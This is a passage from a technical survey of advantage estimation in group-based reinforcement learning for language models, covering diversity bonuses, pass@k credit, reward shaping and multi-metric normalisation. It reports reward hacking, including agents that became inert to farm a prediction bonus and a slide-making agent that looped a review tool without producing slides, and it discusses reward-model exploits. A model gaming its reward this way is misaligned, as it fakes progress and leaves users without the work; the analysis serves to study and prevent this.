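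*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) reaches the true gradient differently, by sampling more responses than a set requires, scoring many overlapping sets, and crediting each response with the average score of the sets that contain it. A set's score is its average correctness multiplied by the diversity of its strategies, so a wrong answer can get a positive advantage for trying a new approach. The method can't run when the set is the entire group.

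With a reward of this kind, using larger groups doesn't fix the shortfall from an ordinary baseline. Gao and colleagues calculate that training with such a baseline would reach 67% of Team-GRPO's objective in groups of two but only 44% in groups of eight, because the policy settles on a single correct strategy.

### Where training ends up

The identity also predicts the policy at which training stops. Every answer that survives must have the same value of $\text{own}+\alpha\,\text{ext}$. With a symmetric diversity bonus, this gives

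$$\pi(y)=\frac{\max(f(y)-\nu,\,0)}{(1+\alpha)\lambda}$$

where $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Gao and colleagues tested the formula on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that chose among four options of quality 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. They used mean-only GRPO and could read the policy exactly from the model's output probabilities.

| Method | Group size | $\lambda$ | Predicted policy (%) | Trained policy (%) |
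|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only GRPO | 2 | 0, 1 or 5 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean-only GRPO | 4 | 1 | 87.5, 12.5, 0, 0 | 87.8, 12.2, 0, 0 |
| Mean-only GRPO | 8 | 1 | 79.2, 20.8, 0, 0 | 79.7, 20.3, 0, 0 |
| Independent baseline | 2 | 1 | 75.0, 25.0, 0, 0 | 75.8, 24.2, 0, 0 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 1 | 53.7, 28.7, 13.8, 3.7 | 53.2, 28.8, 13.6, 4.5 |
| Mean-only GRPO | 4 | 3 | 53.7, 28.7, 13.8, 3.7 | 53.8, 28.6, 13.0, 4.6 |

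In all 12 runs with a predicted policy, the absolute errors over the four options summed to at most 0.018. The last row confirms that tripling a symmetric bonus repairs the loss in groups of four.

A more realistic test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model answered as a random adult from a given country. The reward for answer $y$ was $2t(y)$ minus the share of other responses in the group that gave the same answer, where $t(y)$ is the share of people in that country who gave answer $y$. The expected group average of this reward is highest when the model's distribution equals $t$. The table gives the squared distance between the model's distribution and the human distribution on 510 unseen questions, which was 0.20 for the untrained model.

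| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Independent baseline | 0.13 | same expected update | same expected update |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With groups of two, the model trained with mean-only GRPO gave nearly the same answer every time on 97% of the test items. Dividing by the standard deviation made no real difference (0.51). The theory predicts this collapse onto the majority answer, and also that larger groups will not remove the error. For a question on which people split 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, training with groups of eight would end with the model giving the two most popular answers about 68% and 32% of the time and never giving the others. Because the reward here is symmetric, a larger penalty for repeated answers would also have fixed the error in groups of four or eight.

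*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) had already built a larger penalty into its reward, which is twice the difference between an answer's target share and its share among the other responses. The doubling makes the average update exact without a group baseline. GRPO still subtracts the group mean, which adds a push towards fewer distinct answers with a weight of $1/G$. In the GlobalOpinionQA experiment, this subtraction reduced accuracy somewhat in groups of four (0.096 against Team-GRPO's 0.074, where lower is better) but not measurably in groups of eight.

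Arabi and colleagues used groups of 64, a size at which the push hardly matters. When told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, their 1.5-billion-parameter model gave "heads" a probability of 68% before training and 4% after. On families of distributions absent from training, the median distance from the target, beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance, fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Supervised training on the target probabilities reduced this distance to 0.41 but also lowered an instruction-following score from 0.51 to 0.28.

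A reward that kept only the sign of each difference worked about as well, except on distributions with many rare outcomes, where the median distance was 0.60 instead of 0.10. An outcome that should appear once in 1,000 samples is usually absent from the other 63 responses, so a response containing it gets a reward of +1 whatever the outcome's exact target frequency. The outcome's probability keeps rising until it is about ten times too high. Rewards that discard magnitudes can therefore be a poor choice for matching exact frequencies.

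### Diversity in open-ended answers

Gao and colleagues also trained on open-ended requests with the reward $q(1+2D)$, where $D$ is a response's average distance from its groupmates. They tested on NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct answers among ten responses to each prompt and computes a set utility by adding up the quality of the novel ones. The results are averages over three runs.

| Model | Group size | Set utility | Distinct answers in ten | Quality of first answer |
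|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| Mean-only GRPO | 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| Mean-only GRPO | 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

Asked for a random prime below 50, the mean-only GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. Halving the bonus for mean-only GRPO in groups of two raised the number of distinct answers from 2.65 to 3.19, which is consistent with the two-response formula. A separate language-model judge also preferred the sets from Team-GRPO at both group sizes. Mean-only GRPO's first answers scored higher, however, so it would still be the better choice for someone who reads only one answer.

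Larger groups do not always lose diversity. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the group mean in groups of eight. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 5.49 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.28 before training and 2.08 after GRPO on quality alone. They multiplied quality by diversity, so a response that matched all the others in its group received no reward, whereas in Gao and colleagues' reward it keeps its full quality score. This stronger bonus probably left enough incentive for diversity after the mean was subtracted, although the models and measures of distance also differed.

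Anschel and colleagues' method also worked despite the flaw in their argument. After training, their models chose almost uniformly from unseen lists, and a 32-billion-parameter model gave 147 unique answers in 500 attempts at open-ended requests, up from 24. In the list task, every valid item is equally good, so any positive weight on the repetition penalty makes their frequencies equal. A weakened penalty gives the wrong result when responses differ in quality or the target is uneven.

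### Best of k attempts

If the aim is for at least one of $k$ attempts to succeed, the objective is the expected maximum of the $k$ scores. For scores of 0 or 1, this is pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt is correct. If the trainer gave every response its group's maximum score and then subtracted the group mean, every reward would become zero and contribute nothing to the gradient.

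*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) instead samples $n$ responses and credits each in proportion to the average maximum reward over all sets of $k$ that contain it. Suppose one of eight responses is correct and $k=4$. Every set containing the correct response succeeds, while only 3/7 of the sets containing a given wrong response do. If five or more of the eight are correct, every set of four succeeds and the prompt gives no training signal. Prompts that the policy usually solves therefore contribute little to training for pass@k.

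Walder and Karkhanis warn that an ordinary leave-one-out baseline introduces bias here, because every response's credit depends on all the others. For this particular credit, however, the bias is only one of scale. A given response appears in $(k-1)/(n-1)$ of the sets that determine each groupmate's credit, so its effect on their total is $k-1$ times its effect on its own credit. With $\alpha=-1/(n-1)$, the expected update is the true gradient multiplied by

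$$1-\frac{k-1}{n-1}=\frac{n-k}{n-1}$$

The direction is right, but the step shrinks to zero when $k=n$. Mixing this credit with an ordinary reward without compensating for the factor would also be wrong.

The bias can change the gradient's direction when the credit is a response's improvement on the best of $k-1$ others. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) shows that a leave-one-out baseline still depends on the response being scored, because a high score for that response reduces the others' improvements. Subtracting the mean credit mixes in the gradient for the best of $k-1$. The paper's leave-two-out baseline recalculates each other response's credit without the one being scored. The resulting advantage is the average maximum over sets that include the response, minus the average maximum over sets that exclude it. In the example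 with one correct response in eight, the correct one gets +1 and each wrong one gets -1/7.

On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding this baseline cut gradient variance by 77% compared with using the improvement alone. It also raised average pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Training a model to succeed within several attempts can lower its success rate on a single attempt. When Walder and Karkhanis trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for pass@8 instead of pass@1, its success rate on MATH with 16 attempts rose from 42.6% to 48.4%, but its single-attempt rate fell from 22.2% to 20.7%. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes this kind of trade-off to how pass@k training weights prompts. Each prompt's weight is the derivative of pass@k with respect to its success rate $p$, which is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$.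 For $k=8$, the weight is 5.6 at a success rate of 5% and 0.06 at 50%. If training on some prompts hurts performance on others, this weighting can lower the average success rate.

### Why ranks work without a team objective

Rank-scaled rewards also depend on the whole group, but the correction for diversity bonuses would remove their training signal. Choi and colleagues' rewards for a group of four are +2, +0.67, -0.67 and -2, which sum to zero whatever the responses are, so every policy has the same expected group total. If one response is removed, the remaining three are re-ranked with rewards of +2, 0 and -2, which also sum to zero. Team-GRPO therefore gives every response an advantage of exactly zero.

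In the notation above, a response's gain is its groupmates' loss, so $\text{ext}(y)=-\text{own}(y)$ and

$$\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y)=(1-\alpha)\,\text{own}(y)$$

With $\alpha=1$, no training signal remains. Ranks train the policy only because the update credits each response for its own wins and doesn't penalize it for the losses it causes other responses. This is why Yu's result about win rates needed a frozen copy of the policy as the opponent. The policy always wins half of its comparisons against an opponent that improves in step with it.

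The mean of the ranks is already zero, so a negative $\alpha$ only changes the size of the step and does no harm here. But a developer who adds a diversity bonus to rank-scaled rewards can't apply Team-GRPO to the sum, because that would remove the ranks and leave only the bonus. Instead, the trainer has to compute one advantage for the ranks with $\alpha=0$ and another for the bonus with $\alpha=1$, then add them. The average rank reward also can't measure progress, because it stays constant while the raw scores rise or fall.

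### Competition in the update

The policy writes each response without access to the others, so responses can't learn to sabotage one another, despite what the word "tournament" could suggest. A response affects the others' rewards only through the scoring rule, after all of them are complete. In the survey experiment, giving the majority answer lowered the rewards of other responses that gave it, but the negative $\alpha$ made that answer more likely, and the resulting policy repeated it.

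When a judge processes a group of responses in a shared context, as Niu and colleagues' Ranking Reward Model does, the wording of one response could in principle change how the judge orders the others. The policy would then be exploiting the judge rather than altering the other responses.

Agents in a shared environment can interfere with each other directly. *CoMaTrack* (2026) uses GRPO to train two four-legged robots, a tracker that follows a person and an opponent that competes for the same target. The opponent can cross the tracker's path, block its way or hide the person from view. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language-model agents read a shared debate history before each new proposal and are rewarded for both success at the task and success against the other agents. In both settings, an agent can respond to what a rival has just done, so rewarding relative success can train it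 to obstruct the rival as well as to do the task better.

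## Adding bonuses and combining several metrics

Developers often add rewards for partial progress, correct formatting or brevity to the task score. These bonuses can give the policy something to learn from when the task score is almost always zero. They can also change which policy is best, although one kind of bonus provably can't.

### Bonuses that preserve the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered an agent that moves between states and collects a reward at each step. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential whenever it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

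$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\gamma=1$ means no discounting. The theorem states that adding $F$ to the rewards leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The reason is that the payments cancel. Over an episode that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

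because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has zero potential, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent did. The same holds from any later state onwards, so the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ changes from $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The shift is the same for every action, so the best action stays the best.

The potential must depend only on the state, not on the policy. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach a final state with zero potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus gives this guarantee without further knowledge of the environment.

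Klassen's (2016) lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how an ordinary bonus fails. The agent loses 1 for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal, and the developer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. Going one step forward and one step back then earns $2-1=1$, so an agent that loops forever does better than one that finishes. With a potential that rises by 3 per step, the agent loses an extra 3 on the step back, so each loop loses 2 overall. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

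The potential-based shaping theorem is of little use when the trainer gives each response a single advantage. If the potential is zero once the response is complete, shaping adds the same total to every response to a prompt, and subtracting the baseline removes it. Shaping of this kind can speed up learning only when different steps get different credit. If the final potential varies between responses, the trainer has added a bonus equal to that potential, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

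### How a small coefficient cancels

Most bonuses in language-model training aren't potential-based, and developers rely on a small coefficient to keep them harmless. If success is worth 1 and the bonus is at most 0.01, a failed response can't earn more than a successful one by collecting the bonus. But the small coefficient only limits the bonus's effect on rewards, not on the advantages that GRPO computes from them.

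Suppose all four attempts at a task fail and earn bonuses of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. Their standard deviation is 0.00112, so dividing by it turns these tiny differences into advantages of ordinary size.

| Advantage | Four failures | Four failures, bonuses ten times larger | Same bonuses, but the last attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | -1.34, -0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | -1.34, -0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | -0.580, -0.577, -0.575, +1.732 |
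| Ranks, from +2 to -2 | -2, -0.67, +0.67, +2 | -2, -0.67, +0.67, +2 | -2, -0.67, +0.67, +2 |
| Mean-only GRPO | -0.0015, -0.0005, +0.0005, +0.0015 | -0.015, -0.005, +0.005, +0.015 | -0.25, -0.25, -0.25, +0.75 |

If attempt $i$ earns a bonus $\lambda s_i$ and every attempt has the same task score, the coefficient $\lambda$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i-\lambda\bar{s}}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

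The small constant that implementations add to the denominator limits this only when the bonuses are very small. With a constant of $10^{-6}$, the bonuses in the example would have to be about a thousand times smaller before the constant roughly halved their effect.

Under GRPO, one success in a group restores the intended priorities, as the last column shows. The bonus dominates only in groups that would otherwise give no learning signal, but on hard tasks most groups are like this. At a success rate of 5%, all four attempts fail 81% of the time. Ranking is worse in this respect because it also gives the bonus full weight among the failures in mixed groups. A failed attempt with a bonus of 0.003 gets +0.67 even though another attempt in its group succeeded.

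### The dark-room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports 74 training runs in which Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained as agents. Most of the runs used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment, where the reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the model also had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A rule-based checker scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the model received a bonus of 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step.

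These changes telescope, so the bonuses add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, or 1% of the reward for success. The theorem doesn't cover this bonus, even though it looks potential-based, because the potential depends on the policy's own predictions and not just on the state of the environment.

Training with the bonus caused the policy to collapse at every model size. On 140 test games, success fell from 17.9% to 0% for the smallest model, from 42.9% to 0.7% for the middle one, and from 45.0% to 0% for the largest. Prediction accuracy reached 100%. When Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter policy, it repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy policy. The collapsed policy also made fewer invalid moves. It had made its observations easy to predict by doing almost nothing. The paper's title refers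 to an old puzzle about why a mind that minimises surprise, as some theories propose, wouldn't simply stay in a dark room.

The collapse reinforces itself. As the policy becomes more predictable, it succeeds less often, so more groups consist entirely of failures and the bonus determines more of the update. The share of all-failure groups rose to 100% in the runs where it was recorded.

Lowering the coefficient didn't help the 4-billion-parameter model, as the algebra predicts:

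| Bonus coefficient | Largest advantages in all-failed groups | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

(Four attempts alone could not produce advantages this large. The training code pooled all the steps of the four attempts, up to 200 in total, and with that many values a single advantage can reach about 14.)

This sweep alone doesn't prove that the bonus caused the collapse. The reward also included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and if that penalty had dominated the spread in rewards, changing the bonus coefficient would have made no difference either. But runs with the same penalty and no bonus never collapsed.

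The strongest evidence comes from changing one part of the training at a time. These are results for the 4-billion-parameter model on the same 140 games:

| Prediction bonus | Treatment of the group | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | Divide by standard deviation | 42.9% |
| Yes | Divide by standard deviation | 0.7% |
| Yes | Divide, but drop groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |
| Yes | Subtract the mean only | 52.9% |
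| No | Subtract the mean only | 57.9% |

Removing only the division prevented the collapse and restored success to at least the baseline. The bonus still did not help, since the mean-only run without it did about as well or better. Results from other ways of computing advantages support the same explanation. Runs with a leave-one-out baseline, a learned critic or a divisor calculated over the whole batch did not collapse with the bonus, while a method that forms groups at individual steps and divides within them did. Each of these results comes from a single run.

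The division must be removed before the policy collapses. Wang removed it from a run that had already been at zero success for 70 training steps, and success stayed at zero for the next 50. Gradually reducing the coefficient to zero prevented collapse only if the reduction finished while success was still rising.

The failure also occurred in WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives partial credit for similar products. With a catalogue of 1,000 products, the bonus cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and subtracting only the mean restored it to 59.4%. With 1.18 million products, the run with the bonus matched its baseline of 29.2% for about 60 steps and then fell to 0.5%. Groups in WebShop seldom have exactly equal task scores, so a bonus can evidently outweigh the task scores even when they are only close.

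### Which bonuses are dangerous

Wang proposes judging a bonus by its variance within groups, not its average size. Under group-wise division, a bonus is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while that variation dominates the advantage. A bonus that every attempt soon earns in full becomes a constant, and subtracting the mean removes it.

Tests of other bonuses on the 4-billion-parameter model partly support this. A bonus for reporting confidence soon became constant, and the run did not collapse, though it scored 38.6% on the 140 games, below the 44.1% average of three baseline runs. A bonus for improvements in prediction accuracy kept varying, and that run scored 32.1%. But a bonus for recalling information also kept varying, and its run scored 44.3%, about the same as the baseline, so the criterion would have wrongly flagged that bonus.

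Random bonuses with the same variance as the original reduced success during training to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for the baseline, so a complete collapse seems to require a bonus that the policy can learn to control. Control isn't sufficient, though, because the policy could also control the accuracy and recall bonuses, which didn't cause a complete collapse. Failing the criterion is best treated as a reason to look more closely at a bonus, and a bonus that passes could still do harm. Wang also recorded only batch averages, and so never directly measured the bonus's share of the variance within groups.

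The paper also gives an early-warning rule. It raises an alarm once all of the following have happened in a run:

- the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, has declined;
- prediction accuracy has reached 95%;
- episodes have reached 95% of the maximum length.

Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied the rule to 14 others. It detected all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps before success reached the floor, and raised one false alarm among the 11 healthy runs, for the confidence bonus. Entropy alone would have been misleading, because it also fell in runs that were learning well. Success starts to decline well before it reaches the floor, and no run recovered once the decline began, so a warning of 13 steps may come too late.

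The main limits are that one author tested one family of models, with one agent framework and mostly one type of bonus. Many variants had only one random seed, and the training budget was a quarter of the usual one. The cancellation follows from algebra, so it will occur in any group with equal task scores. Whether and how quickly it ruins a policy probably depends on the bonus and the task.

Using the same information outside the reward gave mixed results. When Wang trained the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the correct predictions through a separate supervised loss, success averaged 59.5% over three seeds, compared with 44.1% without that loss. Shuffled predictions and random words worked at least as well in matched comparisons, so the benefit didn't come from learning how the environment behaves. On the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs with the correct predictions collapsed.

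### Normalising each metric separately

Adding a bonus is one case of combining several metrics into one advantage. The usual method adds the scores and then normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (*GDPO*), which instead normalises each metric within the group, adds the results, and then normalises over the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of metrics.

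The GDPO paper objects that adding the rewards first makes different outcomes look the same. Suppose two responses are judged pass or fail on correctness and on format. The table shows the advantage of the better response, and the other response gets the negative of that value. The table omits GDPO's final batch step, which only rescales these values.

| Metrics passed by each response | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add | Add, subtract the mean only |
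|---|---|---|---|
| None and one | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| None and both | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One and both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correctness only and format only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Liu and colleagues report 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because their standard deviation divides by $G-1$.) With ordinary GRPO, a response that passes both metrics when the other passes neither earns no more than if it had passed only one. Normalising each metric separately restores the difference, but so does leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

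Liu and colleagues reject that simpler remedy partly because it produces fewer distinct advantage values in larger groups. This is a weak argument, since adding random noise would also increase the number of distinct values. One of their examples is also mistaken. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one metric and 0, 0 and 1 on another, so all the totals are 1 and GRPO gives them zero advantage. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the two normalised scores cancel exactly, but they write that its advantages would be nonzero.

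Separate normalisation divides every metric by its standard deviation within each group, the same step that cancelled the coefficient, so a rare failure gets a large penalty however trivial the metric is. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and only one response, a correct one, has the wrong format. Its advantage is +1 for correctness and -2.65 for format, or -1.65 in total. A wrong answer in the right format gets $-1+0.38=-0.62$. Training therefore discourages the correct answer more than the wrong one, although both passed exactly one metric.

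A developer can reduce the problem by weighting the metrics after normalising them. With a weight of 0.1 on format, the correct answer gets +0.74 and the wrong one -0.96. Multiplying the raw format score by 0.1 would have no effect, because normalising cancels the scaling. But even a small weight may not be enough. Wang normalised the prediction bonus separately and limited its contribution to 0.1. The two runs didn't collapse, but they reached only 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for their baselines.

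In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, separate normalisation usually helped. They trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from -3 to 3. Averaged over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
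| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The same mechanism may explain both the dark-room results and the failure of mean-only GRPO to learn the format. When all four responses had the same correctness score, dividing by the standard deviation turned differences in format into full-sized advantages. Here the developers wanted the model to learn the format, so the amplification was useful. Without it, the format score had a range of 1 while correctness had a range of 6, and 100 training steps may have been too few to learn the format. A larger weight on format might have fixed this without any division, but the comparison doesn't include that setup.

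On math problems, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Method | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
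| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When the length reward did not depend on correctness, both methods made answers much shorter but less accurate. The policy quickly learned to write short answers because that is easier than writing correct ones. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better and made the effect of the weight more predictable.

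GDPO didn't outperform GRPO on every measure. On the same model with the unconditional reward, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five mathematics benchmarks. In a coding experiment with rewards for passing tests, being brief and not crashing, the two methods passed similar shares of the tests, but GDPO's programs crashed less often.

A trainer doesn't have to add metrics together when each one concerns a different part of the response. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve a problem and then state their confidence in the answer. The solution's tokens get an advantage based on correctness, and the confidence statement's tokens get one based on calibration. This prevents a poorly calibrated confidence statement from discouraging a good solution.

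The confidence score needs its own baseline, because its expected value depends on whether the solution was correct. Pavlenko and colleagues therefore compare each confidence statement only with others that followed a solution with the same result, correct or wrong. If a group contains just one correct solution, the confidence statement that follows it is compared only with itself, so it gets no update. The method matched a carefully designed combined reward on accuracy and calibration, but it works only when the text divides cleanly into parts.

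### Length penalties

Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct works for scores of 0 or 1, but a reward model's scores have no clear point at which an answer becomes correct. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, replace the condition with multiplication. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), turns the raw score $R_i$ of a response with length $\ell_i$ into

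$$R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the group and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha=0.33$, a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its score, one half as long keeps 86%, and one that is 50% longer keeps 67%. A wrong answer scores zero at any length.

The usual additive penalty subtracts an amount based on length from every response's reward. In a group of wrong answers, the rewards then differ only because of length, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortest wrong answer a large positive advantage. The division also cancels the strength of the penalty, just as it cancelled the bonus coefficient. In Li and colleagues' experiments, additive penalties shortened responses rapidly and damaged performance at every strength they tried. If the penalty multiplies the reward instead, a group of wrong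 answers produces no training signal.

Li and colleagues also conclude that multiplication weakens the penalty when scores are low. This is true of the rewards, but division can undo this weakening. If every response in a group scores $c$, the rescaled rewards are all proportional to $c$, so the division cancels it. A group whose responses all score 0.05 gets the same push towards brevity as one whose responses all score 0.95. Only a score of exactly zero removes the push. The method also requires non-negative scores. If wrong answers scored -1, multiplying by a smaller factor would bring the rewards of long wrong answers closer to zero, and so reward their length.

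To choose $\alpha$, they require that a response with the group's highest score and average length should not get a negative advantage:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha}\ \ge\ \text{mean of the rescaled rewards}$$

They test several values early in training and keep the largest that meets the condition in at least 99.9% of cases. Groups in which every response has the top score can't meet it unless all the responses are the same length, because shorter responses gain more than longer ones lose. The trainer discards those groups.

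The scores are higher or similar, and the responses are much shorter. The mathematics and coding rows are for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the chat row is for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 42.4%, 10,956 tokens | 41.6%, 7,504 tokens |
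| Arena-Hard (chat) | 90.6%, 2,343 tokens | 92.8%, 1,178 tokens |

Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved because shorter responses spread the reward over fewer irrelevant tokens. This explanation is plausible given how GRPO assigns credit, but they did not test it separately. A penalty of $\alpha=1$ shortened responses further but lost most of the performance gain, so the penalty's strength still matters when groups contain mixed scores.

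Because GR³ compares lengths within the group, doubling the length of every response leaves all the rewards unchanged. This lets hard problems have longer answers than easy ones, but it also means that developers can't tell from the average reward whether responses are getting longer and have to track length directly.

### A step bonus and a safe action

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce slide presentations by calling 14 tools over up to 35 turns. The reward for each step was the change in the presentation's quality score, plus 0.01 if the action succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed, with another 0.1 for finishing.

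They describe this as potential-based shaping, but only the quality changes have that form. Those changes add up to the final quality minus the initial quality, so they give the task reward a part at a time. The 0.01 doesn't cancel, so a policy can keep collecting it without changing anything, much as the simulated cyclist collected rewards by riding in circles.

Over the first 200 steps, average quality rose from 0.544 to 0.724, and the share of presentations the model completed rose from 70.8% to 95.8%. By step 300 the model had begun to repeatedly call a tool that reviews the presentation and always reports success. At step 1,000 it called this tool on all 35 turns, earned 0.35 in bonuses and made no slides. The average training reward had meanwhile improved from -0.95 to around -0.1, so the reward curve did not show the failure.

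Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus, the lack of a KL penalty, and the use of only two responses per group, which reduces every comparison to +1 and -1. A single run can't separate these causes, and the bonus may have mattered less than they think. A good presentation earned about 0.7 for quality alone, twice the total from reviewing on every turn, so the bonus did not make the loop the best strategy for a whole presentation. The highest average training reward they report for the later steps is 0.000. If successful reviews had earned the 0.01 in training, batches full of them should have averaged slightly more than zero.

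The penalties for failure are another possible explanation. During training, a failed tool call scored -1 and an unreadable one -2, while a review always scored about zero. Each sample was at most 1,024 tokens long, so training probably compared individual tool calls rather than finished presentations. In a group of one tool call and one review, a call that fails more often than it succeeds gets a negative average advantage, however much it improves the slides when it works. Removing the 0.01 bonus would not remove this incentive to choose reviews.

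## When the metric itself is wrong

Even without bonuses, the main score can reward the wrong thing. A reward model may overrate text unlike anything in its training data, and a test suite may pass a broken program. An exploit is a response that scores higher than it deserves and the policy can learn to repeat. The harm it does depends on the kind of error in its score and on how the trainer compares it with other responses.

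### One exploited score

Suppose response D in the group of four scores 10 instead of 0.95 because it contains a phrase that the reward model overrates.

| Advantage | A (0.50) | B (0.52) | C (0.55) | D (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted | -2.39 | -2.37 | -2.34 | +7.11 |
| GRPO | -0.58 | -0.58 | -0.57 | +1.73 |
| Ranks, from +2 to -2 | -2.00 | -0.67 | +0.67 | +2.00 |

When only the mean is subtracted, D's advantage is 22 times the +0.32 it got for a score of 0.95, which is enough to dominate a batch. Also dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantage at 1.73, almost the same as before. The advantage of a lone exploit has the same limit, $\sqrt{G-1}$, as the penalty for a lone failure.

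The division shrinks the differences between the honest responses' advantages when D's score is very high. C's advantage was 0.27 higher than A's when D scored 0.95, but it is only 0.01 higher when D scores 10, so the update hardly distinguishes between them. Ranking avoids this because its advantages are the same for either score.

D still comes first in every row. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO's advantage always rises with the score within a group, so an exploit that outscores an honest response also gets a higher advantage. The same is true of ranks. Limiting the advantage makes each step towards the exploit smaller but doesn't change the direction.

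If valid scores never exceed 1, a developer can simply reject a score of 10. That works only for exploits with impossible scores.

### Capping the score against a fixed reference

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, limit the score before the trainer computes any advantage. They argue that a reward should have an upper bound, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their rule, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with $M$ responses that the reference model wrote to the same prompt:

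$$R_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y_m^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference response. The slope of $\sigma$ is 0.25 when the two scores are equal and below 0.001 when the new response scores seven points higher. A policy that already scores well above the reference therefore gains almost nothing by raising its score further.

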